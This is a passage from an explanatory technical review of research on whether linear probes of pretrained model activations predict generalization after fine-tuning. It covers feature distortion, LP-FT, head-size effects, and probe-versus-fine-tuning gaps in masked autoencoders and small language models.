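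| Pre-linearity | frequency of subjects in pretraining text | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| Pre-linearity | all four | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall | Pre-linearity | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The controlled figures are partial correlations, which correlate what is left of the two measures after removing whatever a linear regression on the controls can predict. Of the single controls, the number of answers matters most, as expected, since choosing among five answers is easier for both the probe and the fine-tuned model than choosing among fifty.

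The correlations hardly depend on the category of the labels, the random assignment or the training seed. Mehri and Schütze repeated the experiment on their smallest model, MiniCPM5-2B-Base, with labels from 13 other categories, such as artifacts, events and locations. They had to leave out categories with fewer than 86 usable names, such as food. The correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Three runs on the same model, each with a new random assignment of animals and a new training seed, gave correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92. On ten of the models, three such runs over 17 of the relations gave correlations between 0.78 and 0.95.

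Categories with fewer than 86 usable names, including food, had to be left out. The correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Three runs on the same model, each with a new random assignment of animals and a new training seed, gave correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92. On ten of the models, three such runs over 17 of the relations gave correlations between 0.78 and 0.95.

### Recall as a rival predictor

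A model that can recall Munich's continent might solve the task in two steps, first retrieving "Europe" and then the animal that goes with it. If so, Recall should predict Generalization whether or not a linear probe can read the continent. On its own, Recall accounts for 40% to 55% of the variation in Generalization across relations (the square of its correlation), compared with 76% to 85% for Pre-linearity. Much of Recall's share overlaps with Pre-linearity's, because relations that the model recalls well also tend to be linearly readable. Recall still accounts for 16% to 34% of the variation that Pre-linearity leaves unexplained.

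The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe, like the fine-tuned model, learns from labelled examples before it classifies new places, whereas Recall uses a single prompt with no examples. In the population relation, for instance, the lowest answer is "lowest population (150 to 39,653)", a phrase that is unlikely to appear in pretraining text. A model might score badly on Recall because the phrase is unfamiliar, even if its activations distinguish small towns from large ones. Adding solved examples to the prompt would make the comparison fairer.

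*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) measures recall more generously, by checking whether a model ever produces the right answer when researchers sample varied responses before fine-tuning. The task was to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing genes, with their identifier codes. This measure predicted generalization to unseen terms, but that generalization was rare. Of 379 terms missing from the training data that the model initially got wrong, it learned to answer only 5.8%. Each term has its own code, so one pairing reveals little about the next, whereas many places in the continent task share an answer.

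### What the wrong answers have in common

The correlations compare whole relations, but Mehri and Schütze also looked at individual mistakes, which the relabelling makes easy to interpret. If the fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. They collected 37,571 such errors and checked whether each matched one of the probe's top three answers for that subject or one of the original model's top three. They also considered three simpler explanations, including the most common answer among the five training subjects with the most similar activations. When several explanations predicted the same wrong answer, they divided the credit equally among those explanations.

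Some matches will occur by chance, especially if a fine-tuned model overuses certain labels. Mehri and Schütze therefore shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors, which preserves any preference for particular labels but breaks the link with the subjects. The wrong answer was among the probe's top three for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling. It was among the original model's top three for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The probe's margin over chance is about three times the original model's, at 12.7 percentage points compared with 4.2.

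Compared with the correlations, these shared errors are stronger evidence that fine-tuning builds on the structure the probe reads, because a relation's overall difficulty cannot explain why the probe and the fine-tuned model put the same town in the same wrong place. The evidence is still indirect. Both learn from the same subjects, and sharing training examples may be enough to produce similar mistakes.

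### Why some relations are linear

Hernandez and colleagues studied how a model gets from a subject to an answer, for example from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". They approximated this computation with a linear relational embedding (LRE):

o ≈ βWs + b

s is the activation at the subject in a middle layer, and o is the final-layer activation from which the model produces its answer. The matrix W, averaged over eight examples, describes how small changes in s affect o. W tends to understate these changes, so the scaling factor β corrects for this, and b is an offset. An LRE comes from the model's own computation, without the separate training a probe requires.

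Faithfulness measures how often an LRE gives the same answer as the model. Causality measures how often an edit to s, calculated by inverting W, changes the model's answer to the one for another subject, such as from "trumpet" to "guitar". In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, LREs reproduced the model's answers for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations tested. For company chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although the model correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The model can recall these facts, but not through a linear relation, which makes them natural candidates for inert facts.

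Frequency in pretraining text explains part of the difference between relations. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and answers of each relation appeared together in the training data of OLMo, a family of open models. These counts had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality of the LREs, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of subjects alone. In OLMo-7B, causality was consistently high once a relation's subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model named the constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples, but the causality of the LRE was 44%.

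Mehri and Schütze control for how often subjects appear but not for how often subjects and answers appear together, which predicted linearity better in Merullo and colleagues' experiments. Frequent co-occurrence might make a relation both easier to probe and easier to generalize from, and controlling for subject frequency would remove only part of that effect.

The variety of the text matters as well as the quantity. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each listing six facts such as an employer and a birthplace. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with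 different wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6% correctly. A model that saw the same biography of each person 1,350 times still failed to generalize.

Nearly linear probes suggested why. When the model had seen only one biography per person in pretraining, a probe could not identify the employer from the person's name. It succeeded only just before the employer appeared in the text, so the model had apparently learned to predict each fact from the preceding ones. When the pretraining text was varied, the probe could read all six facts from the name. Across pretraining sets, the probe's accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This is a rare case of researchers deliberately changing how a model stores facts, though they did so by rewriting the pretraining text rather than altering the representation directly.

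If the information has to be attached to the subject, its linearity should be detectable before the prompt specifies a relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested this in OLMo-3-7B in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. From the neutral prompt "… is known for", they estimated which words each subject's activation made more likely. They then checked how highly this list ranked the model's answer for each of 28 relations. The ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's LRE, even though the method used no information about the relation. The gender associated with a name was easier to decode than the ranking implied, and a person's mother or father was harder, probably because gender has very few possible answers while a parent's name has hundreds.

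The continent probe likewise measures what the model already associates with Paris. In "Paris is located in", the activation at "Paris" depends only on that word and anything before it, so it would be the same if the sentence were about the language spoken there. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that LREs extract broad properties, such as the country associated with something, rather than separate relations. If Mehri and Schütze's 70 relations share properties in this way, they amount to fewer than 70 independent tests, and the confidence intervals around the correlations are too narrow.

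### Whether fine-tuning reuses the direction

Mehri and Schütze give strong evidence that their probe predicts generalization, but they do not directly test whether fine-tuning amplifies the directions the probe found. They do not run the original probe on the fine-tuned model, compare directions before and after training, or remove a direction to see whether generalization gets worse. They also probe "Munich" in a sentence about geography but test the fine-tuned model on it in a sentence about a fictional book, where a different direction might separate the continents.

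The probe also uses only the 16 directions along which a relation's subjects vary most, so a concept that lies along a low-variance direction would get a low Pre-linearity score even if a probe on the full activations could read it perfectly. A high score therefore means both that the concept is linearly readable and that it accounts for much of the variation between subjects. Its share of the variation is the rival explanation from the brain-recording models, and whitening does not remove it, because whitening rescales the 16 directions only after they have been selected by variance. Probing the full activations would help to separate the two explanations. A nonlinear classifier trained on the same subjects would show whether linearity matters or whether any measure of how well the subjects separate would work as well.

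It is easier to intervene directly in an artificial setting. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their random seeds and never saw the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between lines joining pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning problem used four cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test problems mixed the two groups. Although the models had similar pretraining losses, their accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

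In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the residual stream throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed problems rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement came from the correct geometry and not just from giving each city a consistent marker. They also raised the accuracy of two poorly generalizing models to 0.28 and 0.27 by training them to match a good model's internal activations. Training them to match its outputs had no such effect. These results show that a representation in place before fine-tuning can cause better generalization, which Mehri and Schütze's correlations cannot establish.

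However, a linear probe was a much weaker forecast here. Yang and Park probed each pretrained model for the answer to the new task. Across all 278 models, the correlation between probe score and later accuracy was only 0.32, though the top tenth by probe score included 7 of the 15 models that later generalized best, where a random tenth would include one or two. Mehri and Schütze compare relations within one model, while Yang and Park compare models on one task. A probe that ranks relations well may therefore still be a poor guide to which of several similar models to fine-tune.

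The correlation rose to 0.64 when Yang and Park penalized changes to the activations during fine-tuning. Without the penalty, models with poor representations could still fit the training problems by reshaping those representations, but most then failed on the mixed problems. The models whose weights changed least tended to generalize best.

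## Training the output layer first, then the whole network

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues had already found a pattern like Yang and Park's in image classifiers, and worked out a possible reason for it, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing used as a training method, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new output layer, or head. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those in the training set but less accurate on images from other sources.

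Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) trains the head on frozen features before training the whole network. It bears on the forecast because the head from the first stage is a linear probe. The theory therefore describes what happens to a feature when training of the whole network starts from a probe that already uses it, and when it starts from a random head.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images

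Kumar and colleagues used six training sets and ten out-of-distribution test sets. In one pair, the training images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the test images show brown bears and polar bears. For another, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. For a third, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. They chose learning rates and stopping points using only in-distribution images.

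| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution sets. The two exceptions were sets whose creators had tried to replicate the original training data. Linear probing had its largest lead on the sketch dataset, at 79.7% to 55.5%. Without that dataset, its average advantage falls from 6.9 to 5.0 percentage points. LP-FT matched or beat both methods on nine sets, and on the tenth it trailed linear probing by 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error.

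Overfitting late in training does not explain the gap. When Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point that gave the best out-of-distribution accuracy, full fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

Which method did better depended on the quality of the pretrained features. On the animal dataset, linear probing was more accurate out of distribution than full fine-tuning, at 82.2% to 77.8%. Kumar and colleagues also tried a network from an older pretraining method, which was about 10% less accurate on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark. With that network, full fine-tuning was more accurate, at 71% to 66%, presumably because the features needed changing.

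### How fine-tuning distorts a feature

Kumar and colleagues analysed a network with two linear layers, f(x) = v·Bx. The matrix B turns the input x into features, and the head v combines the features into an output. If the correct output is y, the error is e = y − v·Bx. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent changes the two layers as follows:

change in B ∝ e v xᵀ

change in v ∝ e Bx

The change in B is the error times the head times the input. If an input u is at right angles to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and the features Bu never change. But the head does change, and it applies to every input. It ends up fitting the new features of the training inputs while u still has its old ones, a mismatch called feature distortion.

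A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the model has a single pretrained feature, b = (1,1), and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The feature is then perfect, and the ideal head is 1. The head starts at 0, and the only training input is (1,0), with the label 1.

Only v and b₁ can change, because the second coordinate of the training input is zero. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, v grows at a rate proportional to e·b₁ and b₁ at a rate proportional to e·v, so v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1. Training stops when v·b₁ = 1, and solving the two equations gives v = 0.786 and b = (1.272, 1). The network has amplified the feature by 27% along the training input and rotated it by about 7°. The input (0,1) now gets an output of 0.786 instead of 1, even though the network fits its training data perfectly.

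The weights that rotate here are the ones applied to the input. If x is an activation from an earlier, frozen layer, b plays the same role as a probe's weight vector w.

Starting the head at other values gives different results:

| Head at start | Head at end | Feature at end | Rotation | Output for (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.786 | (1.272, 1) | 6.8° | 0.786 |
| 0.5 | 0.832 | (1.201, 1) | 5.2° | 0.832 |
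| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0° | 1 |
| 2 | 1.817 | (0.550, 1) | 16.2° | 1.817 |

A linear probe trained on the same single example would learn a head of 1. Fine-tuning from there changes nothing because the error is already zero. With a head of 2, the initial prediction is too large, so fine-tuning shrinks the feature along the training input instead of amplifying it.

The learning rate also affects the result. Changing it equally in both layers makes no difference as long as the steps are tiny, because training follows the same path at a different speed. But if the head learns ten times as fast as the feature, the rotation falls from 6.8° to 1.3°, and (0,1) gets 0.957. Larger steps can also change the result. A single step of the right size takes the head from 0 to 1 without moving the feature, because the feature's gradient is multiplied by a head that is still zero.

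### The general theorem

For any number of features, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error L at every moment of full fine-tuning:

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖)/(1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here k is the number of features, w\* is the vector of true coefficients, and σ measures how much the new inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. θ is the angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. ε is the error in the pretrained features, and φ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one.

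The proof generalises the conserved quantity in the example to show that some inputs get the wrong output whichever way training goes. Inputs outside the span of the training data keep their pretrained features, so the head has to move close to its ideal value to do well on them. But the head cannot move far without changing the features of the training inputs, and the ideal head then gives the wrong output on those.

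The bound is informative only when the pretrained features are good. If ε exceeds the first term, the right-hand side is negative and the bound holds trivially. Kumar and colleagues' proof that LP-FT avoids distortion is narrower still, covering only perfect pretrained features. Linear probing alone would make no errors in that case, so the evidence that the second stage helps comes from the experiments.

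To check the mechanism in a real network, they measured how far the features of the animal images moved during training. With full fine-tuning, the average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution ones. The out-of-distribution features moved less, as predicted, but still 89% as far as the in-distribution ones, whereas in the linear model features outside the training span do not move at all. With LP-FT, the features moved much less, by only 0.0011 and 0.0009 respectively. These distances do not distinguish amplification from rotation, because a feature vector can move equally far along an existing direction or at right angles to it.

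### Why a good probe can predict preservation

The example suggests that probe accuracy cannot predict amplification unless the forecaster also knows how the head is initialized, though Kumar and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The error multiplies every change to the features, so if fine-tuning starts from a probe that already fits the labels, the features change little. High probe accuracy then predicts that fine-tuning will preserve the feature rather than amplify it. The same feature is just as decodable when the head starts at zero, but in that case the network amplifies it.

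The conclusion is less stark for classifiers, because perfect accuracy does not mean zero error. A probe that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on every example has an accuracy of 100%, but it still leaves an error of 0.1 on each. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, studied what this remaining error does. For a feature vector z, they break each training step into three factors:

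change in z ∝ average of (similarity between examples) × (direction set by the head) × (label − predicted probability)

Ren and colleagues call the last factor the energy, and they varied it by training the head alone, or probing, for different lengths of time before fine-tuning the whole network. After long probing, the features hardly moved. After moderate probing, fine-tuning stretched the features but mostly kept their direction, which made overlapping classes easier to separate. This is close to the amplification that linear probes are meant to forecast. After little or no probing, the head's direction changed rapidly early in fine-tuning, and the features moved unpredictably. They prove part of this pattern for a two-layer linear model and report the same trend in several larger networks.

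They also tested whether the fine-tuned features were still compatible with one another. They trained seven networks with different amounts of probing, then combined every head with every feature extractor, without further training. Networks with moderate or long probing could exchange heads with almost no loss, but those with little or no probing could not, even though plots of their features looked similar. Swapping heads resembles running an old probe on a fine-tuned model and can reveal a change that a newly trained probe would miss.

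Preserving the features is not always best. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to classify a smaller set of images, they got the highest accuracy by stopping the probe before it converged. They recommend choosing the stopping point by validation accuracy, because nobody knows in advance how much the features should change. A forecast made before fine-tuning would need that information.

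### The size of the head in language models

Kumar and colleagues' experiments used image models. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to RoBERTa with a new classification head. Their method, based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), treats fine-tuning as a small change around the starting weights, so that a first-order approximation describes it. For a head V, the approximation is

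change in features ≈ η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ δᵢ

where η is the learning rate, K measures how much a weight update on training example xᵢ affects the features of x, and δᵢ is the gap between the label and the predicted probabilities. Probing reduces δᵢ, as in Ren and colleagues' account. But the size of V matters as well.

Training moves the features in proportion to V, and the output multiplies that change by V again. With a head ten times as large, the same update therefore moves the features ten times as far and, through them, moves the output a hundred times as far. The features then need to move only a tenth as far to change the output by a given amount. This argument holds only if the learning rate is low enough, and researchers do usually choose a lower one for the second stage of LP-FT.

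Probing gives the head large weights because the cross-entropy loss penalises low probabilities for the correct class. Once a classifier gets most examples right, scaling up its weights reduces the loss further by making its predictions more confident. Full fine-tuning can also reduce the loss by changing the features, but probing trains only the head.

The table gives the results for two small datasets, RTE and CB, in which the model judges whether one text follows from another. Separability is Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares the spread between classes with the spread within them.

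| Dataset | Training | Head norm | Feature difference from pretrained | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Before training | 0.78 | none | 86 |
| RTE | Full fine-tuning | 0.78 | 21.6 | 14,200 |
| RTE | LP-FT | 31.0 | 4.7 | 157 |
| CB | Before training | 0.95 | none | 81,400 |
| CB | Full fine-tuning | 0.96 | 22.1 | 739 million |
| CB | LP-FT | 24.8 | 12.0 | 6.5 million |

On RTE, full fine-tuning multiplied separability by about 165, whereas LP-FT less than doubled it. This suggests that starting from a trained probe leads to less amplification, although the ratio does not show whether the classes moved apart along their original direction. On CB, LP-FT also increased separability less than full fine-tuning did, but still multiplied it by about 80.

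Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head just before training the whole network, to separate the effect of the head's size from that of its accuracy. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, whether the head was random or already trained by probing. At the same size, probed heads produced smaller changes than random ones, so the head's fit to the labels also matters.

LP-FT changes the features only slightly, but one of their measurements suggests that these changes matter. They split the first-order change in the output into a part that comes from reweighting the pretrained features and a part that comes from changing them. On CB, changing the features accounted for about 20% of the total for full fine-tuning but essentially all of it for LP-FT. Most of the reweighting happens during probing, and the head is so large that even slight feature changes have large effects. A small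 distance between the old and new features is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has learned nothing new.

The large head also makes the model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 percentage points after LP-FT, compared with 53 after full fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant fitted on validation data reduced the gap to 14 points for LP-FT and 26 for full fine-tuning.

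Tomihari and Sato also show that, in the linear model, LoRA changes features in approximately the same way as full fine-tuning, up to a constant factor. In RoBERTa, probing before LoRA reduced the feature difference from 10.6 to 4.6 on RTE and from 19.2 to 9.1 on CB. The main weakness of the analysis is its approximation, which covers one pass through the data and assumes small changes. Full fine-tuning changed these features a great deal.

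### When the pretrained features are incomplete

Later work has challenged LP-FT as a remedy more than it has challenged the distortion result. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) consider a task that needs one feature the pretrained network lacks. In their experiment, the correct output is a sum of 21 features. The network starts with 20 of them and one unused unit with small random weights. It must learn the last feature from 4,000 examples.

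Linear probing cannot represent the missing feature, so it compensates by adjusting the head's weights on the other 20. Training the whole network then has to undo those adjustments, and because all layers learn at the same rate, it also moves the pretrained features. LP-FT did well at first, but its test error then rose. Boursier and Flammarion measured distortion by refitting the head to the original pretraining task, in effect probing for the old features. By the end, LP-FT had distorted the pretrained features about as much as full fine-tuning.

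Training the head much faster than the rest of the network caused almost no distortion. The head then stays close to its best fit throughout training, and the unused unit changes far faster than the others because its weights are small. In the limiting case, Boursier and Flammarion prove that this method finds the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, regardless of the number m of features the network already has. Learning all m + 1 features from scratch would take at least on the order of m·d examples. The proof assumes orthogonal features and an input dimension much larger than m².

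Kumar and colleagues reported the opposite ranking on their animal dataset, where LP-FT beat a higher learning rate for the head. The two results may be compatible, because LP-FT should do best when features need very little change, and *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) puts that dataset in this category. The same study added harder training examples to LP-FT to discourage models from relying on the simplest available cue. These variants distorted the features about as much as ordinary LP-FT, so reduced distortion cannot fully explain any further improvement.

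Boursier and Flammarion's experiment means that probing for one concept is not enough to forecast what fine-tuning will do to it. A probe could read each of the 20 original features perfectly before fine-tuning, yet fine-tuning distorted them because the task also required something else. Whether fine-tuning preserves a feature depends on how well the existing features fit the whole task.

A large head is not always desirable either. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) pretrained an image network on 98 classes and fine-tuned it on two others, repeating this for 50 random splits. Shrinking the head before fine-tuning improved accuracy with an intermediate number of training examples. Since Tomihari and Sato found that larger heads reduce feature change, this result suggests that some feature change was useful for these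 tasks, where the test images came from the same two classes as the training images.

Anguita and colleagues also derive when fine-tuning favours pretrained features at all. They use a simplified network in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights. Many combinations of coefficients β fit the fine-tuning data, and the starting weights determine which one training selects. In one limit, it selects the combination with the smallest value of

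Σ β²(fine-tuned)/|β(pretrained)|

so a feature with a coefficient twice as large after pretraining costs half as much to use. This is a precise version of the idea that fine-tuning builds on what is already strong. In other limits, including that of a very large starting head, the cost does not depend on the pretrained coefficients. Between these limits, the network can reuse pretrained features while concentrating on the few that the new task needs. In the image network, shrinking the head produced the pattern expected of this intermediate case, with fine-tuned features that occupied fewer dimensions but stayed aligned with the pretrained ones.

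Other tests give mixed results. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found LP-FT generally ineffective when there was little training data, and often worse than leaving most of the network frozen. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compared linear probing with full fine-tuning in models of brain recordings, but did not test LP-FT. One model scored 53.6 with probing and 34.0 with full fine-tuning on one dataset, and 35.2 and 19.5 on another. The study attributes the lower scores to feature distortion. But a model with a different pretraining objective often did better with full fine-tuning, so training every layer does not always cause distortion.

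### Language models that keep their output layer

In all these experiments except some of the theoretical ones, the head for the new task started from random weights or from a probe. A language model that becomes an assistant usually keeps its output layer from pretraining, which scores every token in its vocabulary, so the argument about random heads does not apply directly. Kumar and colleagues suggested a similar approach for image models, starting the head from a classifier built from the names of the classes.

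If the pretrained output layer already gives roughly the right answers, the error starts low and the features should change little. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) offers some support for this. The paper reports fine-tuning a masked language model on 14 tasks, using prompts that let it answer by filling in a word. With a meaningful prompt, a first-order approximation around the pretrained weights often described the training well, as one would expect if only small changes were needed. However, the approximation failed on some tasks, and the experiments covered only classification with few examples.

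A probe can also succeed when the output layer starts with a large error. For example, Mehri and Schütze's arbitrary animal labels produced plenty of initial error for fine-tuning to change the features, however accurate the probe was.

The output layer also affects the direction of that change. Suppose a model gives nearly all its probability to the answers "yes" and "no". When the correct answer is "yes", the gradient pushes the final activation along u(yes) − u(no), the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors in the output layer. A head trained as a probe would instead push it along the probe's own weights. If the concept's direction is at a large angle to u(yes) − u(no), fine-tuning will tend to add a component along u(yes) − u(no), which is rotation rather than amplification. This is an inference from the gradient, and it applies most directly to the last layer, because changes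 in earlier layers reach the output through the rest of the network.

The claim that features stay fixed outside the span of the training data is also weaker for language models. A thousand training answers of 100 tokens each give every layer 100,000 activation vectors. If these vectors have 4,096 dimensions, they will usually span the whole space, though unevenly, so fine-tuning can change the features of almost any input to some extent.

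Even the geometry of the features does not show whether fine-tuning has damaged them. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) describes interventions that change the orientation of a network's activations while preserving every distance between them. A newly trained probe could separate the classes just as well afterwards, but the effect on the network's behaviour varied with its state, because the later layers were still fitted to the original orientation.

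## Probe scores as a prediction of fine-tuned accuracy

A low probe score does not always forecast failure or slow learning in fine-tuning. Masked autoencoders, image models that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, are a well-known counterexample. A linear probe identifies the subject of a photograph less accurately from their activations than from those of a leading competing model, but they are more accurate than that model after both are fine-tuned.

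### Masked autoencoders

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) divides each image into patches, hides a random 75% of them and trains a network to reconstruct the missing pixels. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a smaller decoder uses the encoder's output to fill in the rest. After pretraining, the paper discards the decoder and tests the encoder on ImageNet.

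They compared it with MoCo v3 and BEiT. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. BEiT also hides patches but predicts a code for each one instead of its pixels. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for all three methods with the same architecture, ViT-Large, a 24-block transformer.

| Pretraining | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Gap |
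|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 77.6% | 84.1% | 6.5 |
| Masked autoencoder | 75.8% | 85.9% | 10.1 |
| BEiT | 52.1% | 85.2% | 33.1 |

A developer who chose by probe score would pick the model with the lowest accuracy after fine-tuning. But the same network reached 82.6% when He and colleagues trained it on ImageNet's labels without any pretraining. With about a million labelled images, fine-tuning could produce most of the fine-tuned models' accuracy even if the pretrained model contained nothing useful. A low probe score followed by high fine-tuned accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the probe missed something.

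Partial fine-tuning is better evidence, because it leaves most of the pretrained weights unchanged. He et al. tested a masked autoencoder with shorter pretraining, on which a linear probe reached 73.5% and full fine-tuning 84.9%. Training only the last block and the classifier gave 81.0%, which closes about two-thirds of the gap. The other blocks were frozen, so their output must already have contained much of the information the probe missed. Training four or six blocks came close to full fine-tuning. MoCo v3 had a better probe score than the masked autoencoder but did worse at every level of partial fine-tuning.

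Kaiming He and colleagues conclude that the masked autoencoder's features are strong but nonlinear. For example, a feature is nonlinear if it is present when two coordinates of the activation have the same sign, as in (1,1) and (−1,−1), and absent when the signs differ. The two classes have the same mean, so no direction separates them, but the product of the coordinates separates them perfectly.

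Their best evidence for this explanation is that training only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in the last block, which is half of that block, raised accuracy from 73.5% to 79.1%. The classifier reads a single summary token, and the MLP transforms each token separately, so the gain cannot have come from information in other tokens. But this result does not isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because the pretrained MLP may have been specialised for reconstructing pixels, in which case retraining it also undid that specialisation. The fine-tuning runs also altered the training images more heavily than the probe run did.

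Specialisation in reconstruction seems to affect the probe. Increasing the decoder's depth from one block to eight raised probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but raised full fine-tuning accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. He et al. suggest that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, and that a deep enough decoder takes over this work from the encoder. Fine-tuning can adapt the encoder's last layers to the new task, but a probe uses them as they are.

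He et al. describe probe accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy as largely uncorrelated, which is a little too strong. Across the 19 configurations in their main comparison, the correlation is about 0.5, or 0.35 without the configuration that did worst after fine-tuning. However, the probe scores range over 14 percentage points and the fine-tuned scores over less than 3, so most of the differences between probe scores disappear with fine-tuning.

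### Information in the wrong place

Part of the probe's difficulty comes from how the model summarises an image. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]* found that the summary token of a masked autoencoder spreads its attention almost evenly over all 196 patches of an image, while in MoCo v3 and similar models it concentrates on a few.

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which patches it averages. Suppose, for example, that a bird covers 10 of an image's 196 patches and shifts the activation of each of those 10 by one standard deviation along some direction, while the patches otherwise vary independently. A probe that averages all 196 patches can detect the bird with at most 64% accuracy, while one that averages only the 10 that the bird covers can reach 94%.

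Przewięźlikowski and colleagues kept the pretrained weights frozen and trained a linear function to set each patch's weight in the average. In the smaller ViT-Base, this raised the masked autoencoder's ImageNet accuracy from 67.8% to 71.6%, while MoCo v3 stayed at 75.1%. On a dataset of bird species, the masked autoencoder improved from 45.8% to 65.9%.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) reports larger gains on ImageNet from a probe that learns several sets of attention weights. For the masked autoencoder in ViT-Base, a linear probe reached 67.7%, the attentive probe 75.6% and full fine-tuning 83.6%. The attentive probe closed half the gap between the linear probe and full fine-tuning without changing any pretrained weights. In ViT-Large, it closed only a third. The best LoRA run in ViT-Base reached 76.7%, about a point more than the attentive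 probe.

Przewięźlikowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning a masked autoencoder also makes its summary token more selective about which patches it draws from. This makes it harder to tell whether fine-tuning amplified an existing direction or learned a new one. The patches could represent a bird along the same direction as before, while the summary token gathers more from the patches that contain the bird. A probe on the summary token would then improve a lot, even though the main change was in how much of the patches' information reached the token.

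### Semantic roles at four model sizes

Similar gaps appear in language models. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) pretrained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and tested whether they could identify who did what to whom. Given the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the model has to mark "the dog". The F1 score measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer.

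They compared full fine-tuning with training a linear output layer on frozen transformer blocks. As a baseline, they trained the output layer on frozen, randomly initialised blocks.

| Transformer parameters | Random, frozen | Pretrained, frozen | Full fine-tuning | Gap between last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 8.2 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 13.7 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 20.2 |
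| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 21.1 |

The four models rank in the same order by frozen score as by fine-tuned score, but the differences between them are smaller in the frozen scores. From the smallest model to the largest, the frozen score rises by 8 points and the fine-tuned score by 21. The largest model with frozen blocks scores no higher than the smallest model after full fine-tuning.

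Part of the frozen score may not come from pretraining. Griffiths and Musolesi kept training the token embeddings, the input vectors that represent each token, because the models had never seen the separator between question and sentence used in that way. When they trained only the separator's embedding and the output layer, the advantage over random blocks fell from 18.6 points to 3.6 in the largest model and from 18.1 to 2.7 in the next largest. The two smallest models had no significant advantage.

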